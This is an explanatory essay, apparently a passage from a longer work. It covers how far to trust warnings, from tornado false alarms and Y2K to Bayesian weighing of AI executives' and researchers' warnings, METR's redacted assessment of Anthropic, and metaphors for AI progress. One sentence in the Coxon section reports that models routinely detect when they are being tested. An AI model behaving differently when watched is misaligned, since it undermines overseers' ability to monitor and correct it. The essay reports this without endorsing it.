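If residents don't notice how often warnings are false alarms, something else has to explain why more people die where false alarms are common. Tornadoes in those places may be hard to forecast and also dangerous for other reasons, which a statistical analysis can only partly allow for. Or the people who lose faith in warnings may be those who handle many of them, such as school principals, employers and local broadcasters. Neither study can show which explanation is right, and Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they had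 done.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms in a laboratory experiment. Volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Those who had seen more false alarms followed the advice less. The experiment had 354 volunteers and the effect was moderate, according to a press release on InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no clear difference, but people trusted and followed the advice more when it included the probability of freezing.

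Including a probability in a warning helps people judge the advice fairly. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A good adviser will therefore recommend salt every night the chance is 20%, even though the road will not freeze on four out of five of those nights. A mayor who hears only "salt the roads" will think the adviser is usually wrong, but a mayor who hears "there is a 20% chance of ice, so salt the roads" will not be surprised by a mild night. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work by 1985 but gave no probability, so people could judge his forecast only as right or wrong.

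The volunteers learned the outcome of every forecast immediately, which made it easy to track how accurate the forecasts were. Most people get a few tornado warnings a year and never find out what happened across the county, which may be why the effect is clearer in the laboratory than in surveys.

How much a false alarm reduces trust seems to depend on its cause as well. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren has sounded repeatedly when there was no danger. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. People have good reason to distrust a siren that malfunctions, but much less reason to distrust tsunami forecasts because one was too high after a real earthquake. Most of the Japanese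 respondents seem to have seen it that way.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning only when they are surer, but then they miss more real events. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that American forecasters had shifted toward this approach without becoming more skilled (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). He saw merit in the change, even though forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave shorter notice, because he and Sutter had linked false alarms to deaths.

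### When preparation makes a warning look mistaken

Evacuating a beach does not stop a tsunami, so everyone can see afterwards whether the warning was right. Other warnings lead people to remove the danger. If they succeed, the disaster does not happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

The best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so in 2000 many programs would read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. Experts warned of problems ranging from wrong bills to failures in banking and power supply. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the experts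 had exaggerated.

The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, England, a program that had not been repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and the hospital gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People disagree about how many failures like this the repairs prevented and how serious they would have been.

The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had done little to prepare, and they got through the start of 2000 about as smoothly as everyone else. He thought most organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the repairs, said they had prevented serious failures. Defenders of the spending add that Italy was not a fair test of what would have happened without the repairs, because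 the less prepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A software company that corrects its product can send the new version to every customer.

The quiet start to 2000 is very weak evidence about whether the Y2K danger was serious or exaggerated. Suppose someone thought the two equally likely, and gave the repairs a 90% chance of working if the danger was serious. A quiet night should lower her estimate that it was serious only from 50% to 47%. She would learn much more from tests that engineers ran before 2000, when they set the clocks of unrepaired systems forward to see what would fail. These tests did find faults, but few people outside the industry saw the results.

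## Who gives the warning, and how far a listener should believe it

The engineers who warned about the Y2K bug had seen test results that the public had not, and many earned their living fixing the bug. Similarly, the heads of AI companies see their models before the public does, and they profit when people believe those models are very powerful. A listener who cannot check the evidence has to decide how much to trust them.

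### The argument from interest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, have made a widely read case for discounting company leaders' predictions. The industry had expected models to keep improving as they got larger. In late 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Within about a month, the common view was that making models larger would no longer bring progress, and that the future lay in letting them compute for longer on each problem. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought it was too early to rule out the old approach. They saw the sudden reversal as a reason to distrust industry leaders' forecasts, and considered these leaders "not significantly better informed than the rest of us."

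Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the essay's point that insiders have an incentive to say whatever suits their commercial interests and "have a track record of doing so." Investors will pay more for shares in a company if they think it is about to build the most powerful technology in history, and ambitious engineers will be keener to work there.

Selection can bias what the public hears about AI even if every speaker is sincere. Company founders, like Anthropic's staff, are a self-selected group, and people who stop believing in the technology are more likely to leave. The leaders who remain could therefore be a poor sample of informed opinion.

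Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reason for doubt that would apply even if every executive were honest and well informed. In April 2025 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a new AI method changes little until someone turns it into a product and people decide to use it. Each of these steps can only happen so fast, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

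In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs much faster than people can, but clinical trials would still take years. Reliability is another obstacle. Willison quotes the essay's example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time, which would make an impressive demonstration but would be too unreliable to use. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a further cause of delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in the real world before it can learn from its failures, and people may not want to be affected by those failures.

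By November 2026 these critics expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They still think AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. They also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation.

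A listener could accept Amodei's date for a "country of geniuses" and still doubt that a century's worth of progress would follow within a few years. In a poll that asks only when AI will reach some level of ability, she would appear to agree with him, though they expect very different lives in 2030.

### What the argument leaves out

The philosopher Dan Williams considers himself a skeptic but thinks skeptics should be more careful. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he points out that people outside the AI companies also expect superintelligence soon, including pioneers of the field and forecasters with impressive records. He rejects the comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that did not work, because AI plainly works in many fields. He thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and less sweeping than believers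 expect.

It is also unclear whether AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful and dangerous. Claims that AI is powerful and close please investors, but claims that it might kill people attract regulators. In September 2026 Axios described the AI companies as panicking because the public disliked AI and both parties might rush to slow or stop it before the election. If the companies were frightening people as a marketing strategy, it was not working. Critics still suspect such a strategy, since only a very powerful product could be that dangerous. But a listener has more reason to discount a company leader's prediction that human-level AI will arrive soon than his warning that his own product may endanger her.

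Todd, who scored forecasts against 18 months of progress, suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 months. That discount allows for salesmanship but still takes the leaders' forecasts seriously.

### Putting numbers on it

A listener can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a warning should change their mind. They need to estimate how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

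Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that AI will cause a catastrophe within a few years unless companies slow down. She thinks an executive with a stake in the technology would have a 90% chance of giving this warning if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the warning would be true in 100, and the executive would give it in 90 of those. It would be false in the other 900, and he would give it in 540. She would therefore hear the warning 630 times, and it would be true 90 times, or about 14%. The warning is some evidence of danger, but it should raise her belief only from 10% to about 14%.

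Now suppose that a researcher gives up her job and a lot of money to say the same thing. Few people would do that even if the danger were real, so the listener puts the probability at 0.3 if the danger is real and only 0.03 if it is not. The researcher then speaks out in 30 of the 100 worlds where the danger is real and in 27 of the 900 where it is not. Of these 57 warnings, 30 are true, which raises the listener's belief from 10% to about 53%.

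The researcher's warning is a costly signal, a statement that people believe more because the speaker gives something up to make it. The sacrifice makes the warning more credible only if it would deter someone who was bluffing more than someone who meant it. The strength of a warning as evidence depends only on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it when it is true than when it is false. The researcher is 10 times as likely, and the executive 1.5 times. The executive is very likely to give a true warning, but his warning is weak evidence because he would probably also give it if it were false.

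It is easy to read too much into the 53%. The researcher's sacrifice shows that she is sincere, but she can still be wrong. If everyone at her company reads the same alarming essays and talks mainly to each other, someone might well resign over a danger that does not exist. Raising the probability of a resignation when there is no danger from 0.03 to 0.15 lowers the listener's belief to 18%.

She should also ask how many people could have resigned. Suppose the company has 100 researchers who decide independently. Each would quit in public with a probability of 3% if the danger were real and 0.3% if it were not, so the ratio is still 10. The chance that at least one of them quits is 95% if the danger is real and 26% if it is not. Hearing that somebody quit raises the listener's belief to 29%. If she learns that exactly one did, her belief should fall to about 7%, below where she started, because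 about three resignations would be typical if the danger were real. The news rarely covers the 99 who stayed. Some of them may agree with the one who left, and their saying so would be further evidence.

Counting executives can mislead in the other direction. If ten of them independently gave the same warning, applying a ratio of 1.5 ten times would take her from 10% to 87%. But they have similar incentives and look at similar graphs, so ten such warnings may provide little more evidence than one. Williams's outsiders matter because they do not have the executives' stake in the companies, though many rely on the same trend lines.

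### Doubting a warning and still preparing for it

A listener who ends up at 14% thinks the warning is probably false, but it may still be worth acting on. Suppose preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 20. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%, so she should have prepared even before the warning, when her estimate was 10%. If preparing averted only half of the loss, the threshold would be 10%, and the executive's warning would justify preparing by raising her estimate above it.

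Williams argues that AI skeptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. A mayor who salts the roads when the chance of ice is 20% is reasoning the same way.

How sure the listener needs to be depends largely on the preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If such a measure costs 12 and averts a loss of 20, it is worth taking only if the loss is more than 60% likely without it, and neither the executive nor the researcher has convinced the listener that it is. She could consistently support public money for studying the risks and oppose a ban on new models, while someone who put the probability at 70% could support both. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to harm from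 AI, whatever its cause, and both skeptics and believers could accept that kind of preparation.

Anyone could also exploit the rule by describing a disaster large enough to justify any precaution. If the loss is 20,000 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 0.005%, and almost any warning would clear it. A listener can protect herself by giving extreme claims a lower starting probability, as Williams does when he says that crazy things rarely happen. But nobody knows how low that probability should be for an event that has never occurred, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

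### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Much of the evidence behind these warnings is private, so listeners judge the speakers instead. According to Axios, the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. Their warnings are therefore often about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe. A speaker who says "You would agree with me if you had seen what I have seen" might be right, but someone could make the same claim just as easily if it were false.

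One solution is to have an outside group investigate. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

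In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated a speed-up factor of about two but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

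A listener can learn very little from the redactions alone, because a company would want to hide material from rivals whether it had strong evidence of rapid progress or only weak evidence and ordinary trade secrets. She has to rely on METR's judgment, which is worth something because METR has less to gain from the answer. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an evaluator would support the executive's warning with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The evaluator's support would then raise the listener's confidence in the warning from 14% to 40%, provided the evaluator has not simply repeated what the executive told it.

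Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what an evaluator can add. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

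The public statement was not false, but it made progress sound slower than the private evidence did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if self-interest led companies to exaggerate. A company also has reasons to be cautious with such a number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company might exaggerate progress to investors and understate it to regulators, so a listener needs to know which audience a number was for before deciding how to correct it.

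Evaluators inside a company can confirm that private evidence exists, publicly disagree with how the company describes it, and say when a conclusion depends on something they cannot publish. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not give other researchers enough information to repeat the analysis, so its account does not help outsiders who distrust METR. It also could not remove the uncertainty, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

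Outsiders can still use test scores to make a rough check. When METR included models from all developers, it got a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Outside evaluations also vary widely in how independent they are. METR (2026) based its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Someone who reads only that "METR evaluated the model" cannot tell whether METR worked this way or spent eleven weeks inside the company.

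People who already followed METR took the November assessment seriously despite the gaps. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had moved many people toward shorter timelines. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But private evidence does not always support the warnings. Naam found AI falling short of the forecasts in OpenAI's and Google's own internal data.

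### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to issue a warning about AI that reached an enormous audience. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

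Axios reported that his announcement had 142 million views by the morning of September 10. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million by September 13. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said the posts had reached 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably secured their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. But his posts attacked OpenAI too, and any slowdown he brought about would probably have lowered the value of those shares.

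Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what pressure to race would make it do later. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. He did not expose any misconduct, and most of what he said was already public. His main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and he was a good witness on that subject.

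*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, quickly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He put the chance that AI would kill humanity at over 10%, but two accounts differed greatly on how soon he expected the danger. Axios gave the period as the next ten years, while paddo gave it as the current decade, which had at most a little over four years left.

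Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. The plan is weaker evidence of insincerity than many people would assume, because a company that took the danger seriously might also keep building if it expected less careful rivals to build the same thing anyway. But the ordinary listener is still left wondering why the companies are racing to build something they fear, which Axios considered the obvious question.

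Politicians responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first." Representative Ted Lieu, another Democrat, renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged a briefing for senators. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the most vocal advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. A listener can also consider each senator's earlier position. Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so his reaction is weak evidence that Coxon's warning had an effect. Cruz's reaction is stronger evidence because it went against his usual position.

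### Whether the sacrifice explains the response

The response fits the idea that people listen to a speaker who gives something up, but the timing fits less well. When Mills reported that Coxon had given up his shares, Coxon's announcement already had over 115 million views, about two-thirds of the total that paddo counted four days later. Early readers could see that Coxon had quit his job, but most could not have known about the shares.

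Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticized the company's approach to safety. He was much more senior than Coxon, but by paddo's count, Coxon's announcement had 28 times as many views, which would put Leike's at around six million. Both had left sought-after jobs, so that alone doesn't explain the gap. Coxon's claim was more frightening, and AI had become far more capable since Leike resigned.

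Amodei's best-known earlier warning was about jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He gave up nothing by saying so, and to an employer the warning could sound like an advertisement, since he was implying that Anthropic's product could do the work of junior staff. He would therefore have had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. It is still too early to judge the forecast, because his five-year window ends in 2030.

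Axios, which had reported such warnings for years, thought people reacted strongly to Coxon's because of the tone and timing. That reaction is a little surprising, because in the October 2025 message test, jobs came first and existential risk last. The two results may be compatible, since people can share a frightening post without signing a petition. The 2025 and 2026 warnings differed in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of the speaker.

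Recent events had also made the audience more receptive. Washington was already worried about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an AI cyberattack that summer involving a company that hosts AI models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, says the incident and the resignation together triggered that month's alarm. Voters were angry about data centers, and with congressional elections two months away, politicians had a reason to be seen responding. Sinha adds that safety fears seem to have taken over the discussion about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. If so, some other event might have set off a similar alarm without Coxon, and this one may fade as the others did.

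The views and speeches show attention, but a change in belief would have to appear in polls. The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which the share of Americans expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose five points between August and September. However, that question was about ability, not danger, and there was other AI news at the time. Quanta Magazine reported on September 8, the day Coxon resigned, that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. Either could have raised expectations of great discoveries from AI, even among people who had never heard of Coxon.

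## The tsunami comparison and its limits

Amodei compared AI to a tsunami, which nobody chooses. Seven months later, Jacob Coxon accused the AI companies of gambling, which they could decide not to do. A listener who took both comparisons seriously would come to different conclusions from each about who is responsible and what anyone can do.

### What the comparison gets right

A tsunami in deep water is almost impossible to see because its crests can be hundreds of miles apart and it rarely stands more than three feet high. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, says that sailors will not normally notice one passing under their ship. NOAA keeps instruments in the deep ocean to detect tsunamis, and the few people reading them may know about a danger for some hours while everyone on the beach sees an ordinary sea.

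AI is similar in that company staff and evaluators see results that most people never see. Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI startup, adds in *Something big is happening in AI* that the public's own experience is out of date. In the essay, which was widely read the same month Amodei spoke of a tsunami, he argued that the free versions of AI tools were more than a year behind the paid ones. He compared judging AI by the free versions to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

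The comparison also fits in its timing. People have to leave while the sea still looks calm, because once the water is in the street, it is too late to walk to the hill. Similarly, a government that waits for clear harm from AI before drafting a law will probably not have the law until some years after the harm.

Long experience is a poor guide in both cases. Someone who has lived by the sea for thirty years has seen about 11,000 calm days, but she cannot infer from them whether an earthquake struck an hour ago. Similarly, if AI is improving quickly, its failure to do her job last year is only weak evidence about whether it will be able to do it next year.

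Other hazards share these similarities with AI, though. Hurricanes and epidemics, for example, also show up in measurements before most people feel them. Its physics, its natural cause and the simple advice that goes with it set the tsunami apart, and AI is quite different in these respects.

### An arrival time that anyone can calculate

A tsunami is so long compared with the depth of the ocean that it moves the whole column of water, from the surface to the floor. Its speed therefore depends only on depth and equals the square root of g × d, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 meters per second squared) and d is the depth in meters. At 4,000 meters, the speed is about 198 meters per second, or roughly 710 kilometers an hour. At 10 meters, it is about 36 kilometers an hour.

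Forecasters who know where the earthquake was and how deep the sea is can add up the travel times along the route. NOAA gives about five hours from the Aleutian Islands to Hawaii, and eight and a half from Portugal to North Carolina. Because the wave's speed depends on the square root of the depth, a 1% error in the charted depths changes the speed by only half a percent, which is a minute and a half on the way to Hawaii.

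No equation like the one for tsunami arrival times predicts when human-level AI will arrive. The closest substitute is a trend in test results, which has no law of physics behind it and could speed up or slow down. Two tsunami forecasters using the same earthquake and the same chart would differ by minutes, but in August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had built their model together, gave median dates for the same milestone that were more than two years apart.

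A listener who takes the comparison literally may therefore think the experts know the date, and decide they are frauds when that date passes. A defender of the comparison can answer that tsunami forecasters are often uncertain too. They can't predict the earthquake, and they often misjudge the height of the wave, as they did in July 2025, when Japan prepared for three meters and the wave reached 1.4. On this reading, AI experts know that something large is coming but not how large.

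The tsunami comparison is reasonable, but it misrepresents what AI forecasters know. Tsunami forecasters are sure when a wave will arrive but unsure how large it will be. Amodei's remark was about how close the wave was, and AI forecasters disagree most about timing.

### How far away a visible wave is

Amodei said the tsunami was close enough to see on the horizon. A person at the water's edge, with eyes 1.7 meters above the sea, can see the surface for about 4.7 kilometers. Most tsunamis slow to between 30 and 50 kilometers an hour near the shore, so a wave at her horizon would reach her in six to nine minutes. She would see a tall crest from farther away, which might give her several more minutes.

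A month before the podcast, Amodei's essay had put the country of geniuses one or two years away. Someone who pictures a wave on the horizon will expect it to arrive sooner. When the next few months are fairly normal, they may conclude that the wave was a trick of the light.

The best reply from a defender of the comparison is that closeness depends on how long the response takes. If a country needs four years to set up a competent AI regulator and human-level AI is two years away, the country is like a person who needs ten minutes to reach high ground and has five. This argument works well for governments but less well for a bookkeeper who could retrain in six months, since two years is not close for her.

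### A wave that people are making

Unlike a tsunami, AI is built by companies, and Amodei, who is warning about it, runs one of them. Angelo included this in the comparison by describing Anthropic as part of the "seismic shift" behind the wave.

A listener may miss this and infer that AI is inevitable and that nobody is to blame for it. The columnist Peggy Noonan, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, imagined people on a beach looking at the wave and thinking "We can't stop it." She also complained that AI executives are good at "the warning that offloads responsibility." Researchers who study metaphor expect this kind of inference. For example, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, write that people who hear economic trouble described as a storm should, in theory, think it beyond anyone's control, while people who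 hear it described as a disease should expect politicians to cure it.

Unlike a tsunami warning, a forecast of human-level AI might change when the predicted event happens if people believe it. It might bring human-level AI closer by drawing in investors, or delay it by persuading governments to restrict the largest training runs. If governments did that and 2028 passed without human-level AI, this would not show that the forecast had been wrong, just as an uneventful New Year's Day in 2000 did not show that the Y2K bug had been harmless.

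Unlike a tsunami, AI development could be slowed if rival companies and countries agreed to do it together, though that would be very hard. A defender of the comparison can reply that, for almost everyone, AI might as well be a natural force. Even Shumer, who works in the industry, says he has almost no influence over it, and a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Shumer also says that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future, and governments know where those people work. People have reached difficult agreements before, and by the autumn Amodei himself was asking for a slowdown.

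### Benefits, and the missing high ground

A tsunami has no benefits, but AI might help find new drugs, and Shumer devotes part of his essay to things he thinks people will enjoy, such as building an app in an hour or having a patient tutor for $20 a month. The comparison could therefore mislead listeners. Some may conclude that there should be no AI at all. Others, who find AI useful every day and haven't been harmed by it, may dismiss the warning.

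The tsunami comparison can reasonably leave out the benefits of AI when the speaker is only raising the alarm. People choosing a policy need to consider those benefits too, because leaving the beach for an afternoon does little harm, while delaying a useful technology could lead to preventable deaths.

The advice for a tsunami is also simple. Everyone should go uphill, and the hill keeps people dry no matter how many climb it. But in Noonan's comparison of AI to a tsunami, the people on the beach ask "Should we run? Which way?", and she ends by wondering whether the land is flat all around.

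Shumer advises individuals to spend an hour a day using the best AI models on real work, build up savings, be careful with new debt, and lean toward work that depends on trust, physical presence or a license. He admits that none of these gives permanent protection. Part of his advice works only while few people follow it. He says that someone who uses AI to finish a three-day analysis in an hour will be the most valuable person in the room, but that the advantage will disappear once everyone has figured it out. Savings are more like a hill in a tsunami, because one family's savings stay useful when the neighbors save too.

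If the tsunami comparison leads people to expect an obvious refuge, they may find none and decide that nothing can be done. A defender of the comparison can reply that high ground was not always obvious either, since somebody had to work out which hills were high enough, put up signs and hold drills. By that argument, a warning about AI is useful even before there is a plan, because it gives people a reason to make one. But it would be more honest to say that there is no plan yet.

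### Rising water, a pandemic and electricity

Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) cites a review in which Matthijs Maas sorted 55 analogies for AI into five categories. Three of the analogies compete most directly with the tsunami, because each gives a different idea of how fast AI is coming, what is driving it and what to do about it.

| Image | Speed | Cause | Remedy |
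|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami | Hours of calm, then everything at once | Nature | Run to high ground |
| Slowly rising water | Decades, with low ground flooding first | Steadily improving computers | Move to work that AI can't do yet |
| The weeks before the pandemic | Weeks | A virus, which people can slow | Prepare early and limit the spread |
| Electricity | Decades | Inventors, companies and customers | Adapt, and make safety rules |

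The image of rising water comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew this landscape for his book *Life 3.0*. In his drawing, height represents how hard a task is for computers, and sea level represents what they can do.

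Unlike the tsunami, this image explains why AI can be superhuman in one field and clumsy in another. It also captures the order of events fairly well, since computers mastered chess long before robots could do housework. Its weakness is that it suggests a slow rise that gives everyone time to move, although nothing in the image sets the speed. Shumer used the same image for something much faster when he described noticing that the water "is now at your chest."

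His main comparison was with February 2020. He writes that a person stockpiling toilet paper then seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet, and that about three weeks later the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is in the same "this seems overblown" phase. The comparison describes the public mood quite well, because it shows how sensible people could be calm and mistaken. But it fits his own forecast badly, because he reports that the people building AI expect it to transform office jobs in one to five years, which is 17 to 87 times as long as three weeks.

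Pedro Pavón writes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people have read Shumer's essay more than 70 million times. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) agree that AI can do complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón objects that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules, all of which take time.

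Pavón is right about AI but not quite right about the virus. American infections in April 2020 were far below what simple doubling had implied, partly because people had started staying at home. The pandemic is a better comparison than the tsunami in that people's behavior changed its course.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan objects instead that AI will not affect everybody equally. It made sense to warn everybody about Covid because anyone could catch it. But patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them, and parents are not ready to leave their children with a humanoid robot. Coogan thinks that people whose jobs are far removed from software had no need to make drastic changes in February 2026. He expects a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. His argument is about jobs, however, so it would not reassure someone worried about extinction.

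People who expect slow change favor comparing AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors after the motors worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. The comparison correctly places the cause with people and suggests familiar remedies, such as safety codes and retraining. But a listener may overlook what Amodei and the AI Futures forecasters see as the difference between the two. AI is already helping to build its successors, which a power station does not do.

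### Crashing waves or a rising tide

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran something close to a test of two of these images in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked which better describes AI's progress at work. They use "crashing wave" to mean that AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, and "rising tide" to mean that it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once.

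The researchers started from the U.S. Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks in each occupation and kept those on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote about 12,000 assignments based on more than 6,000 of these tasks and gave each assignment to five of 41 models. People with experience in the work then supplied over 60,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without editing, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

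Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Longer tasks were only a little harder, with a success rate of 60% falling to about 53% for a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's earlier data on software and research tasks and got a slope four times as steep, which would take 60% down to about 34%. A steep slope produces a wave, because each improvement carries AI from failure to success on tasks of a particular length. The shallower slope in their own data produces a tide, in which success rates rise gradually across tasks of many lengths at once.

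The tide rose quickly. In the spring of 2024, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate was more than 70%. If that pace continued, the models would produce usable work on 88–97% of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end around the time METR estimates that Anthropic's progress began to speed up, so the projection may no longer be an upper bound.

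In their results, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is easy to misread, because their curve is flatter than METR's and a smaller improvement is enough to double the length, yet the result sounds even more dramatic than METR's trend. At a success rate of 60%, a model needs to improve by only about two percentage points to handle tasks twice as long equally well, compared with about eight on METR's curve. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

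The study also covers less of working life than its size suggests. Each assignment had to include all the information needed, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. That leaves out work that requires searching through files or going back and forth with colleagues. The models did best, at 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, and worst, at about 50%, in law. The repair score covers only the written part of those jobs. The ratings measure what AI can do, not whether any employer uses it.

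Mertens and colleagues conclude that workers are less likely to be taken by surprise, and that governments have several years to prepare. But gradual progress on tasks could still bring sudden change in jobs. A job might consist of ten such tasks in a row, all of which have to go right with nobody checking. If AI succeeds at each task 70% of the time, it completes the whole job about 3% of the time. At 88% it completes the job 28% of the time, and at 97% it does so 74% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they rarely are. For years an employer would have no reason to give the job to AI, and then quite soon she would have one.

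### Whether the image changes anyone's mind

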